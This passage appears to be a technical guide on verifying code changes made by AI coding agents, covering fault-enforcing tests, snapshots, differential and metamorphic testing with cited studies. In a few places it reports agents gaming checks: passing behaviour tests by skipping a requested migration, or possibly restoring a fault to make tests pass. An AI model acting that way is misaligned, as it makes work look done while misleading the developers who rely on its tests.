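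In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the call raised that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required some kind of error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones.

### Why the usual acceptance rule causes this

Tools that generate tests normally keep a test only if it passes on the code it was written for. If that code contains a fault, this rule discards every fault-revealing test, because those tests fail on the faulty code, and leaves only weak and fault-enforcing tests. Charoosaei and colleagues found fault-revealing tests only because they kept tests that still failed after the last revision. Among the tests an ordinary tool would have kept, about 11% in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas enforced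 the fault.

The rule has a sensible reason behind it, since most failing tests are bad tests. For every test in the study that failed because of the fault, six to eight others failed on the correct code as well. The researchers suggest that tools report a failing test as a possible fault instead of repairing or discarding it. That would expose some faults, but a person would have to look through many useless reports to find them.

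The problem is also older than language models. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) point out in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* that the earlier test generators EvoSuite and Randoop typically treat the current version as correct. A language model could in principle do better by using the documentation to detect that four people shouldn't receive a refund for three, but the acceptance rule discourages it from acting on that information.

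Fault-enforcing tests tend to keep enforcing their faults as the code changes. The researchers planted the same faults again in the code from each later pull request and reran the tests. At the end of the history they studied, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed with their faults present. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the affected code, so the fault could no longer be planted. Some real faults might have been noticed sooner, because a test written by the developers failed on the fault at some later point in 36% of cases in SciPy, though in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

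The exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary development, because the faults were artificial and the one model tested was small and dates from 2025. A stronger model might recognize more faults, or it might just get better at making its tests pass, as the researchers suspect. They didn't test either possibility. But the effect of the acceptance rule doesn't depend on the model, because it follows from the definitions of the four classes.

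### Tests that match the original program

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, seem at first to have found the reverse. They tested eight language models on 22,374 variants of short Java and Python programs. They started with programs for which a model could write tests that all passed. They then changed each program's behavior, usually by editing one line, and gave the altered program to a fresh session of the model, which hadn't seen the original.

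The average pass rate fell from 100% to 66.5%. Of the 23,977 tests that failed, 99% ran the altered code and passed on the original program. In one case, the original program read a given number of strings and counted the distinct ones, but the altered version skipped the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten distinct strings that required the answer 10, and the altered program printed 9.

Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models were repeating patterns from their training data instead of following the code. The models may also have inferred the program's likely purpose, since a loop that skips the last item looks like a mistake. Neither explanation accounts for all the failures, because the pass rate also fell to 78.9% after edits that didn't change behavior, such as adding an empty `else` branch, so some of the tests were evidently unreliable.

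The two studies differ mainly in how they treated failing tests. Haroon and colleagues gave each model a second attempt only to repair tests that wouldn't compile or run, so a test could keep an expected value that the altered program didn't produce. Charoosaei and colleagues had the model keep revising until the test passed. If the skipped string had been a regression, GPT-5.2's test would have caught it, but the usual acceptance rule would have discarded the test. Relying on such tests would be unwise anyway, because a model can guess that a program for counting strings should count all of them, but not which diner a particular restaurant gives the extra cent to.

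### Record before the agent starts

The practical rule is to record snapshots from the version before the agent's change, never from the version after it. A snapshot taken afterwards compares the new program with itself and is bound to pass. If the agent has already finished, the team can go back to the commit it started from and record there. (If the old version still runs, the team can also compare the two versions live.)

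Charoosaei and colleagues ran the fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request. In 99.8% of the cases they could compare, the faulty behavior wasn't there yet, so a recording of the earlier version would not have contained it. But many pull requests add new behavior, which has no earlier version to record. The expected values then have to come from a requirement, or from a person who checks them against one.

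Smolić, Brčić and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring*, followed this order on a commercial web application of about 19,000 lines. AI models first wrote 382 tests of the existing behavior, and a developer reviewed each batch. The models then reorganized the code and were allowed to alter the test files only in rare cases, such as a renamed variable. These researchers, too, kept only tests that passed on the existing code, which was appropriate here because that code was the reference version.

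Nearly 40% of the tests the models wrote without further guidance ran the code but were ineffective as checks. The team used seeded faults to find these tests, then removed or changed them. The researchers report how the tests and the structure of the code changed, but not how many regressions went undetected, so the case shows that the procedure is workable but not how safe it is.

Even a snapshot recorded at the right time will contain any faults the old program already had, such as the misplaced cent in refunds. This does little harm in a pure refactoring, which is meant to leave behavior unchanged, because the restaurant's customers are no worse off than before.

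The snapshot causes trouble later, when somebody tries to fix the fault. After a programmer corrects the refund order, hundreds of recorded calls fail, and the failures look exactly like a regression. An agent told to make all the tests pass might even put the fault back. It helps to label these tests as unconfirmed behavior, so that the next programmer knows the stored answer could be wrong. If the team needed the snapshot only for the refactoring, they can delete it once the change is merged.

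## Running the old and new code side by side: differential testing

In differential testing, a script gives the old and new versions of a program the same input and compares what they do. It can repeat this thousands of times with new inputs. The old version has to still run, but nobody needs to store its outputs or choose the inputs in advance, as they would for a snapshot.

Differential testing began as a way to test programs whose correct answers nobody knows. In 1981 Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed comparing such a program with a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to do the same job. Barr and colleagues count this among the earliest derived oracles. The drawback was that developers had to write every program twice.

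*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL avoided that problem when testing C compilers, which translate C programs into machine instructions. Several C compilers already existed, so the engineers generated random C programs, ran each one through several compilers, and compared the results. They found new faults every day, mostly in the compilers used for comparison. McKeeman thought the method would also be useful when a company replaces an old compiler. Customers rely on the old behavior, and the comparison flags every result that has changed, whether or not the new result is correct.

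When an agent edits existing code, the code from before the change can serve as the second program, and version control already holds it. Google also compares versions this way. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) explains that ordinary test cases could not keep up with a codebase of billions of lines.

### The procedure

1. Build the old and new versions in isolation from each other.
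2. Generate an input within the scope.
3. Run both versions on it.
4. Compare the effects that the scope names.
5. If they differ, shrink the input to the smallest one that still shows a difference. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Running each version in its own process, with its own copy of the data, keeps the versions from affecting each other. If both write to one database, the new version starts from data that the old one has already changed, so the two no longer receive the same input. Sharing a process is also a problem in Python, which loads a module only once per process and identifies it by name. A script that imports `billing` from the old folder and then from the new one gets the old code both times, so it compares the old version with itself and always passes.

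For the bill splitter, steps 2 to 4 fit in a few lines. Here `old_split` and `new_split` are the two versions under different names.

```python
import random

def outcome(f, call):
    try:
        return repr(f(*call))
    except Exception as error:
        return type(error).__name__

def find_difference(low, high, tries=10_000):
    rng = random.Random(7)
    for _ in range(tries):
        call = (rng.randint(low, high), rng.randint(1, 100))
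        if outcome(old_split, call) != outcome(new_split, call):
            return call
```

A tester thinking of ordinary restaurant bills might draw totals from 0 to 10,000 cents. `find_difference(0, 10_000)` finds nothing, and more attempts wouldn't help, because the two versions agree on all of the roughly one million possible calls in that range. `find_difference(-10_000, 10_000)` finds the refund error almost at once.

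Suppose the first differing call is `split(-8431, 57)`. The old version returns 57 shares and the new one returns 109, so the lists are tedious to compare. A shrinking tool tries a total closer to zero or a smaller number of people, keeps any change that preserves the difference, and stops when no further change does. It ends at `split(-1, 2)`, where the old version returns [0, -1] and the new one returns [0, 0, 0], a case that a programmer can work through by hand. The tool must also keep the input within the scope, or it might shrink the number of people to a negative value.

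Shrinking helps even more when the inputs are large. McKeeman's generated programs were 500 or 600 lines long. The shrinking tool applied 23 kinds of edit, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1, and typically left only a few lines. This could take 10,000 compilations or more, but an engineer no longer had to read the original program.

### Where the inputs come from

Writing the comparison is usually easier than finding inputs that expose a difference. There are five common sources.

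| Source | Would it find the refund error in `split`? |
|---|---|
| Existing tests | Only if one includes a refund that doesn't divide evenly |
| Random generation | Almost at once, if the range includes refunds |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | No sooner than random generation |
| A language model | Probably, if it knows that refunds are in scope |
| Replayed production traffic | Only if the recording contains an uneven refund |

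**Existing tests** take the least extra work. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used them to validate 14 kinds of automatic rewrite, such as swapping the branches of an `if`. The paper applied each rewrite everywhere it fit in three Python projects, and all of the roughly 43,000 tests kept their outcomes. Testing whole projects matters because whether even a tiny edit is safe can depend on distant code. Turning `a + b` into `b + a` is harmless for numbers but changes the result for text, and the line itself may not show whether `a` and `b` are numbers or text.

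But existing tests check only the cases their writers thought of. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared agents' bug fixes with the human developers' fixes, using PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests aimed at the code the fixes changed. PatchDiff found differences in 29.6% of the agents' fixes, while tests from two ordinary generators, which try to execute as much code as possible, found none. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that PatchDiff flagged 260 of the 877 fixes, including 215 that the projects' full test suites had missed. The test suites also caught 23 faulty fixes that PatchDiff hadn't flagged, so it makes sense to run both.

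Random generation suits `split`, which takes two whole numbers, but programs with more structured input need test cases that follow that structure. A C compiler rejects random characters almost immediately, so most of the compiler's code never runs. McKeeman describes seven levels of input, from random characters through grammatical programs to programs that compile, run and avoid operations whose result the C standard leaves open. At the highest level, the engineers also made each program print its variables before finishing, because a wrong value could go unnoticed if it was never printed. Compiler options are inputs too, and when the team first generated them randomly, the first test revealed that one compiler couldn't process its own files.

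**Coverage-guided fuzzing** tracks which parts of the program each input executes. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and makes small random changes to it to reach more. This can uncover rare branches that random inputs would miss. It doesn't help with `split`, which has no branches. A single call for 100 cents and three people executes every line of both versions, so trying a refund adds no coverage.

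A language model can write the inputs directly. *Prefactory* (2026), a tool that replaces hand-written code with calls to existing libraries, has a model write a test script with more than ten inputs, including edge cases. If the old and new code produce different outputs, the tool sends the failing inputs back to the model that proposed the edit. If the script breaks, the model repairs it without changing the edit.

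Ten inputs are few, so it may be better to have the model write a program that generates them. In *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), a model receives the original program and an example input, then writes a generator that turns a fuzzer's random bytes into suitable inputs. For a program that searches a sorted list, the generator produces sorted lists and picks a target that is sometimes present and sometimes absent. The fuzzer then runs both versions of the program on 1,000 different inputs, or for up to 60 seconds, and uses coverage from both. Coverage of the new version is useful because an agent may have added a special case that the old version lacks.

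The researchers tried this on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs. Of the pairs that differed because the second program was a separate solution, the fuzzer detected 92%, while three language models that judged the code without running it detected 51% to 82%. The models also had to supply inputs that would show the difference, and 11% to 86% of those inputs worked. All of the fuzzer's inputs worked, because it reports an input only after that input has produced different outputs.

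Two of the tool's rules would still let some regressions through. It counts the old and new code as agreeing whenever both fail, so it would accept a change from `ZeroDivisionError` to `ValueError`. It also treats inputs that make the original program fail as faults in the generator, so the tests rarely reach error handling. A team that wants to check error behavior would need to change both rules.

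To use **replayed production traffic**, a team copies each real request to both versions, sends the user only the old version's response, and records any difference between the responses. Real traffic includes combinations that a tester may never imagine. Before the Cloudflare outage, for example, a replay that preserved the timing of real lookups could well have produced the mixed cache that changed the record order.

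Replay needs isolation so that a copied payment request doesn't charge the customer again. It also needs to cancel out differences caused by clocks and random identifiers. Adding random inputs from the rest of the scope is useful too, since a quiet week at the restaurant might not include an uneven refund.

### How often AI rewrites change behavior

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, February 2026) measured how often language models change a program's behavior when rewriting it. Dristi and Dwyer gave six models short Python programs from three standard datasets, using one prompt that asked for faster code and another that asked for simpler code. Both prompts included an instruction to return the original if the model couldn't make the change safely.

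The models produced 4,368 rewrites. The researchers removed those that timed out or didn't compile, which left 3,538. They ran each rewrite alongside the original on 2,000 fuzzed inputs if it was a single function and 1,000 if it was a whole program. A single mismatch counted as altered behavior. GPT-4o altered behavior least often, at 19%, followed by Olmo-3 and Qwen-2.5 at 22%, CodeLlama at 26%, StarChat2 at 34% and Codestral at 35%. Rewrites meant to simplify a program altered its behavior as often as those meant to speed it up, at about 26% each.

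The researchers then checked whether the datasets' own tests would have caught the altered programs.

| Dataset | Tests per program | Rewrites compared | Altered | Altered but passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 |
| Total | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 |

The tests missed 202 of the 933 altered programs, or about 22%, but someone deciding whether to accept a rewrite needs to know what share of test-passing rewrites are wrong. If all 2,605 unaltered rewrites passed their tests, 2,807 passed in total, and about 7% of those were altered. If some unaltered rewrites failed, the share is higher. Tests therefore reduced the risk from about 26% to 7% at best, and differential testing found the rest of the known cases.

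More tests didn't necessarily help. APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, but its tests missed a similar share of the altered programs. The researchers suspect that many of the APPS tests follow the same paths through the code.

The models in this study are old. CodeLlama dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and each model had one attempt with no chance to run its code. Current agents run tests and correct their mistakes, so they probably change the behavior of short programs much less often, but people also give them far larger jobs.

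*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) had agents migrate 20 whole projects, including the database SQLite and the compression library zlib, to a different language, framework, platform or build system. Of 520 runs, 252 completed the migration but broke behavior that the tests checked. Only 28 passed every stage. In the last stage, six other agents searched for remaining differences, and they could reject a migration only by supplying a counterexample that anyone could run. The best setup used Claude Opus 5 and scored 47 out of 100.

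Another 30 runs preserved the projects' behavior by skipping the migration. Liang and colleagues point out that unchanged code may pass a behavior check without doing what the user asked. A refactoring needs a separate check that the requested change happened.

Agents also cause regressions when they add features. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests on the same code. For every model, the most common kind of first failure was breaking behavior that the request hadn't asked it to change, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures. Across all failures, such regressions broke protected tests in 1,251 places. In 1,111 of them, the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain. A team that compares every change with the project as it stood before the first request would miss these regressions, because the broken behavior was added after that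 version. The reference version should be the latest one the team has accepted.

### Comparing intermediate results: the Ladybird port

Differential testing worked well in a rewrite of part of Ladybird, an independent web browser. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how the project moved the front half of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. This half parses a script into a syntax tree, which represents the script's structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine executes.

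Kling, Ladybird's founder, used the agents Claude Code and Codex to produce about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, work that Kling estimates would have taken multiple months by hand. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and did for every syntax tree and all the bytecode that the project compared. There were no regressions in 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and compared their output for every script.

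The tests alone could have missed a faulty translation, because a program's final output can be correct despite an internal mistake. Suppose the restaurant's receipt prints only the first diner's share. For the 100-cent refund, both versions of `split` give the first diner -33, so the receipts match. Comparing the full lists that `split` passes to the receipt code reveals the extra share.

Comparing bytecode also checks code that a particular run skips. The bytecode for an `if` statement includes both branches, so a mistake in either one would show up as different bytecode without anyone finding the input that leads there. And since the port didn't change the part of the engine that executes bytecode, identical bytecode should behave the same way whatever the user clicks. For the scripts compared, this is much stronger evidence than a matching web page, but it can't rule out a mistake that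 affects only other scripts.

This comparison also forced the new code to copy details such as how the C++ version assigns temporary storage, because a harmless improvement there would have changed the bytecode and caused a false alarm. Kling acknowledges that the result reads like translated C++ and plans to simplify it once the project is ready to retire the old version. In the meantime, according to Ladybird (2026), the Rust version is on by default, one setting restores the C++ version, and another runs both and compares them.

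Kling stresses that a person directed the work. Kling chose which parts to translate and when, set the style of the new code, and guided the agents with hundreds of short prompts. After the first translation, Kling had different models search the code for mistakes and bad patterns. It also helped that this part of the engine was fairly self-contained and already had extensive tests. The result is encouraging for similar ports, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would do working alone on code with many connections to other systems.

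### When there is no old version

New behavior has no old version to compare against, but a team can have two agents implement the same requirement separately and compare the results. This is Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, which costs much less to build when agents write the code. If both implementations contain the same mistake, however, the comparison passes and users get a fault they did not have before.

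John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that independently written programs fail on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. All of them gave the right answer more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Supporters of building systems from several independent versions attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it.

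*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

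Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, the circle through all three can be very large, while the smallest containing circle only has to span the two outer points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

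The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, and 777 of these include at least one faulty program. By the published counts, the two programs would have disagreed on at least one input in 656 of those 777 pairs, or 84%. In the other 121, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so comparing their outputs would probably have revealed nothing. An 84% detection rate is useful, but it comes from a single task and a million test inputs.

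Using different models helps more than rewording the prompt. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested solutions by 12 models to 224 programming problems. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, where a second solution would be most useful as a check, 72% did. Solutions from the same model shared more failures than those from different models, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. Many of the models were small or dated, but stronger models also tended to repeat their own mistakes.

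A cheaper method compares several programs from one model. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, derive a simple bound for this case. Let E be the probability that a program from the model gives a wrong answer on a random input, and let D be the probability that two such programs disagree. Two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so

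> D ≤ 2E.

If the programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's error rate is at least 5%. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because programs that agree perfectly may all be wrong. With ten programs per task, disagreement revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which the model made errors. In the remaining third, the programs agreed even though some or all were wrong. Using fifty programs per task raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points.

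The bound also assumes that each input has a single correct answer, but real requirements often allow more than one. When researchers examined 77 of the agent fixes that PatchDiff had flagged, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Similarly, if two agents were asked to write `split` from scratch, one might return [34, 33, 33] and the other [33, 33, 34]. Both would satisfy a requirement for whole-cent shares that add up to the bill, so someone at the restaurant would have to decide who pays the extra cent.

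## Checking how outputs relate across runs: metamorphic testing

Both of those answers, [34, 33, 33] and [33, 33, 34], are reasonable, but a test that requires one will reject the other. A looser rule can accept either. For example, if the bill goes up by three cents, each of the three diners should pay one cent more, no matter who pays the leftover cent. A rule like this, which links the outputs of two or more runs of one program on related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation. Metamorphic testing means running the program on such inputs and checking that the relation holds.

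The method is most useful when there is no reference version, either because the feature is new or because the old program no longer runs. It also helps when the output is meant to change but some relation between outputs should still hold. Suppose the restaurant decides that the last diner should pay the extra cent. About 95% of random calls to `split` will then return a different result from the old version, so most snapshots and side-by-side comparisons will fail. The three-cent rule holds before and after the change.

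### Building one test from another

Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). Testers usually learn nothing more from a test once it has passed. Chen and colleagues proposed using its result to construct further tests, assuming that the program still contains a fault even though it gave the correct answer.

One of their examples is binary search, which looks for an item in a sorted list by checking the middle and discarding the half that can't contain it. Their faulty version skips one item too many whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 at position 6. Searches for the neighbors, 18 and 40, should therefore return positions 5 and 7, but the faulty version reports that neither number is in the list.

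Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, define a metamorphic relation formally. Let f be the function that the program is supposed to compute. A relation R is a condition on at least two inputs and their outputs that f always satisfies:

> R(x₁, …, xₖ, f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)), where k ≥ 2.

A test then takes four steps:

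1. Choose a source input, such as 100 cents and three people.
2. Construct a follow-up input from it, such as 103 cents and three people. This step may also use the source output, as the binary search example does.
3. Run the program on both inputs.
4. Check whether the outputs satisfy the relation.

If the outputs don't satisfy the expected relation, at least one of them is wrong, unless the relation itself is wrong. The test can't show which output is incorrect. If the outputs do satisfy the relation, the test has found no fault, but both could still be incorrect.

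Barr and colleagues describe a relation for search engines that doesn't involve arithmetic. If a query should return every page that two narrower queries return, it must return at least as many pages as either of them. For programs with random outputs, a relation can compare statistics from many runs.

### Two relations for the bill splitter

Suppose the old `split` is gone and only the agent's faulty rewrite remains. A tester might write these two relations:

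```python
def add_n(total, n):
    return split(total + n, n) == [s + 1 for s in split(total, n)]

def negate(total, n):
    return sorted(split(-total, n)) == sorted(-s for s in split(total, n))
```

The first requires every share to rise by one cent when the total rises by one cent per person. The second requires a refund to contain the same amounts as the bill, with the signs reversed and in any order. The old `split` satisfied both. The rewrite gives these results for three people:

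| Relation | Source call | Follow-up call | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add n | -100 gives [-33, -33, -33, -33] | -97 gives [-32, -32, -32, -32] | Yes |
| Add n | -1 gives [0, 0, 0, 0] | 2 gives [1, 1, 0] | No |
| Negate | 100 gives [34, 33, 33] | -100 gives [-33, -33, -33, -33] | No |

In the first row, both outputs have four shares instead of three. Because the rewrite makes the same mistake in both runs, each share still rises by one cent and the relation holds. Adding n exposes the fault only when it turns an uneven refund into a bill, which requires a total between -n and 0. About one call in 400,000 within the restaurant's scope meets this condition, so a test of 2,000 random calls would miss the fault more than 99% of the time.

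Negating the total exposes the fault whenever the total doesn't divide evenly, which is the case in about 95% of random calls. This works even on ordinary bills, where the earlier differential test found nothing, because negating a bill makes the follow-up input a refund.

However, negation misses some faults that adding n catches. A version that charged the whole bill to the first diner would return [100, 0, 0] for the bill and [-100, 0, 0] for the refund, which satisfies the negation relation. Adding n would catch the fault, because 103 cents gives [103, 0, 0] instead of the [101, 1, 1] that the relation requires. The choice of relations therefore matters much more than the number of inputs, and relations that fail for different reasons work best together.

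A relation can also expose faults in the old code. If the restaurant wants every diner to get back exactly what they paid, the negation relation should compare the shares in order, without sorting. The old `split` fails this stricter relation on 100 cents because of its misplaced cent. A comparison against the old code would have treated that misplaced cent as correct.

### Rules that need only one run

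Some useful rules apply to a single run. For example, a test can check that the shares in one output add up to the total, and the faulty rewrite fails that test on -100. Such rules aren't metamorphic relations, which by definition involve at least two runs.

For `split`, three single-run properties determine the amounts: there are n whole-cent shares, they add up to the total, and no two differ by more than a cent. Splitting 100 cents among three people, for example, must give 34, 33 and 33 in some order. A tester who doesn't care about the order can check these properties and skip the metamorphic relations. Each check then needs only one run, and if it fails, the tester knows which output is wrong.

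Relations between runs are more valuable when a single answer is hard to check. Chen and colleagues use the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two places. Checking that the route exists is easy, but confirming that no shorter one exists can take as much work as solving the problem again. If every road runs both ways, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. In their example, swapping the start and destination exposes a faulty program because it reports a different distance. With one-way streets, the two distances can legitimately differ, so the relation is invalid.

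### Testing compilers with altered programs

The best-known large success of metamorphic testing is in compiler testing. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) describes its method as a form of differential testing, but the method fits the definition of a metamorphic relation because each test can run a single compiler on two related programs. McKeeman's earlier method needed several compilers to compare.

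Their tool, Orion, runs a C program P on a set of inputs I and records which statements execute. It then randomly deletes some of the statements that didn't, which gives a variant Q. Since the deleted code never ran on those inputs, P and Q must behave the same on them:

> For every input i in I, P(i) = Q(i).

If the compiled versions of P and Q give different outputs for such an input, the compiler has a bug. For example, a billing program run only on a 100-cent bill never reaches its refund code, so removing that code can't change the correct result for that bill.

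Deleting the refund code doesn't affect the output, but it can change how the compiler optimizes the rest of the program. The compiler has to produce code that works for every input, so it analyzes the refund code too. In one test, Orion exposed a fault in the compiler Clang that the developer who fixed it called "very, very concerning". Orion had removed some error exits that never ran, which made the function containing them small enough for Clang to copy into the code that called it. Two optimizations then treated the same piece of memory in incompatible ways, and the resulting program was wrong.

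Using their tool Orion, Le and colleagues filed 195 bug reports in eleven months about GCC and LLVM, two widely used compiler projects. By March 2014 the developers had confirmed 147 distinct bugs and fixed 110 of them. Of the 147, 95 made a compiler silently produce wrong code or code that failed when it ran, 33 crashed the compiler, and 19 made it very slow. None of the original test programs had exposed a bug. An earlier tool, Csmith, which generates random C programs, had found about 40 wrong-code bugs in GCC over several years. Orion found about as many in much less time, even though the developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith had found.

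Nearly all of the reports came from variants of programs that Csmith had generated, but at least some of the bugs also affect ordinary software. Other programmers later ran into one of them when GCC miscompiled the movie player mplayer. UC Davis' *EMI Project* lists 1,602 GCC and LLVM bugs, including some found with the group's later methods, and developers have fixed 1,007 of them.

The relation is reliable only if the transformation is correct. The tool that Orion used to record execution sometimes marked a loop as unexecuted even though part of its body had run. Deleting the loop would have changed the program's behavior and caused a false alarm, so before deleting a statement, Orion also checks that nothing inside it has run.

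### How close a few relations come to a full oracle

Compiler developers can spend months on one relation, but most teams need to know how useful a few quickly chosen ones are. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) gave computer science students three hours of training, then asked them to propose relations for five Java programs. The programs ranged from 153 to 929 lines and did tasks such as multiplying matrices. Each student had 90 minutes per program. The trainers checked the proposals, kept 99 distinct valid relations and rejected 11 others. They usually recognized an invalid relation in less than a minute.

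The researchers put 4,733 seeded faults into the programs, one at a time, and compared three ways of detecting them with about a thousand inputs. Let c be the number of faults found by watching for crashes, o the number found by comparing outputs with the correct program, and r the number found with relations. Their measure is

> M = (r − c) / (o − c).

A score of 0 means that the relations add nothing to crash detection, and a score of 1 means that they catch as many faults as the comparison does. The comparison, which serves as the full oracle, is essentially a differential test against a correct reference version.

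On average, three to six arbitrarily chosen relations were enough to reach a score of 0.9, depending on the program. Using all the relations for a program together gave scores between 0.96 and 1.18. Scores above 1 are possible because the follow-up inputs differ from the random inputs used in the comparison.

Of the 99 individual relations, 19 reached 0.9 alone, while 14 scored below 0.1. Liu and colleagues cite earlier case studies in which the best relations made the program behave very differently in the two runs. The bill splitter fits this pattern, since negation turns a bill into a refund, while adding n usually leaves a refund as a refund.

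To test whether variety helps, four assessors grouped the relations by similarity. Choosing relations from different groups caught more faults overall than choosing at random, although the average gain wasn't statistically significant for two of the five programs.

The researchers use an analogy to explain why a few relations might be enough. Suppose a program should compute a polynomial f but computes a different polynomial g. If neither has a degree above d, they can agree on at most d inputs, so a few random inputs will almost certainly expose the difference. But this works only if the tester knows f's correct value for each input. A relation that holds for f may also hold for g on every input. For example, x² and 2x² both stay the same when x changes sign, so a test based on that symmetry would never tell them apart. A few relations can replace an oracle only if each one rules out many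 of the likely mistakes.

The experiment also revealed three real faults in the original programs, two in one program and one in another. But the programs were small and the students understood their purpose, so three to six relations may be far too few for a large business system.

### Relations proposed by language models

Writing metamorphic relations requires knowing what the program is for. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only about 1% of the tests studied in open-source projects contained one. Language models can propose many more, but someone has to check which are true.

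The studies that Zheng and colleagues review had mixed results. When researchers asked ChatGPT for metamorphic relations for nine systems, many of its suggestions were vague or wrong. In a larger study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed correct relations that human testers had missed, and others that sounded plausible but were incorrect. In another study, on a safety design program for thermal-hydraulic systems, a model given detailed prompts and expert feedback found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more.

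MR-Coupler makes the task easier by looking for pairs of related functions. Given `encrypt` and `decrypt`, for example, a model can readily propose that decrypting an encrypted message should return the original. The tool then prompts the model to write a complete test and runs it on additional inputs.

Xu and colleagues tested the tool with four models on 100 functions from 55 Java projects. Depending on the model, 72% to 85% of the generated tests were valid, meaning that they ran, contained a relation and passed on the latest version of the project. When the researchers simply prompted the same models for tests, 41% to 55% were valid. A test can meet these criteria even if its relation is too weak to catch anything or is false for an input nobody tried. Two people experienced in metamorphic testing therefore examined one generated test for each function. They judged 89 correct and 8 incorrect,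 and couldn't decide about the other 3 because the code was too specialized.

Finding faults was harder. Of 50 real bugs that human-written relations could detect, MR-Coupler caught 22 with its best model, DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode, while plain prompting of that model caught 7. The four models together caught 28. Many of the missed bugs involved business logic that the model couldn't infer from the function alone. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but they would still need information about the business rules from outside the function.

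Nineteen of the 22 bugs showed up under more than one relation. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that variety helps, but it also means that each of those bugs needed only one good relation to expose it.

MR-Coupler's filter has a trade-off similar to that of the acceptance rule for snapshot tests. The tool seeds faults into copies of the current program and discards any test that passes more often on those copies than on the current code. Removing the filter raised false alarms from 5.5% to 9.4% of runnable tests, but also raised the number of bugs caught from 22 to 24. The filter relies on the current code being correct, which it was not in the bug experiment.

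A model might well propose both versions of the negation relation for `split`, one that ignores the order of the shares and one that doesn't. The old code satisfies only the first. Someone at the restaurant has to decide whether the second relation is wrong or reveals a fault in the old code.

### Consistent but wrong

Suppose a rewrite always charges the first diner a cent too much and the last a cent too little. It returns [35, 33, 32] for 100 cents, [36, 34, 33] for 103 and [-32, -33, -35] for -100. Every share rises by one cent when the bill rises by three, the refund contains the same amounts as the bill, and the shares add up to the total. The rewrite passes all three tests because it makes the same error every time.

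A rule that no two shares may differ by more than a cent would catch this version. It would accept one that returns [33, 33, 34], which moves the extra cent from the first diner to the last. That is a regression because the restaurant matches shares to diners by position, and a differential test would report it on the first uneven bill. The tester could add another rule, that larger shares come first, and the rules would then fully specify `split`, but writing a full specification would be a huge task for most programs.

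Passing metamorphic tests is evidence that the program's outputs satisfy the relations the tester chose. It doesn't show that the program behaves like the old version, because the tests don't run that version. When the old version still runs and an agent was supposed to preserve its behavior, comparing the two directly is the stronger check. A few metamorphic relations are still worth adding because they can catch faults that both versions share.

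## Proving that two versions agree on every input

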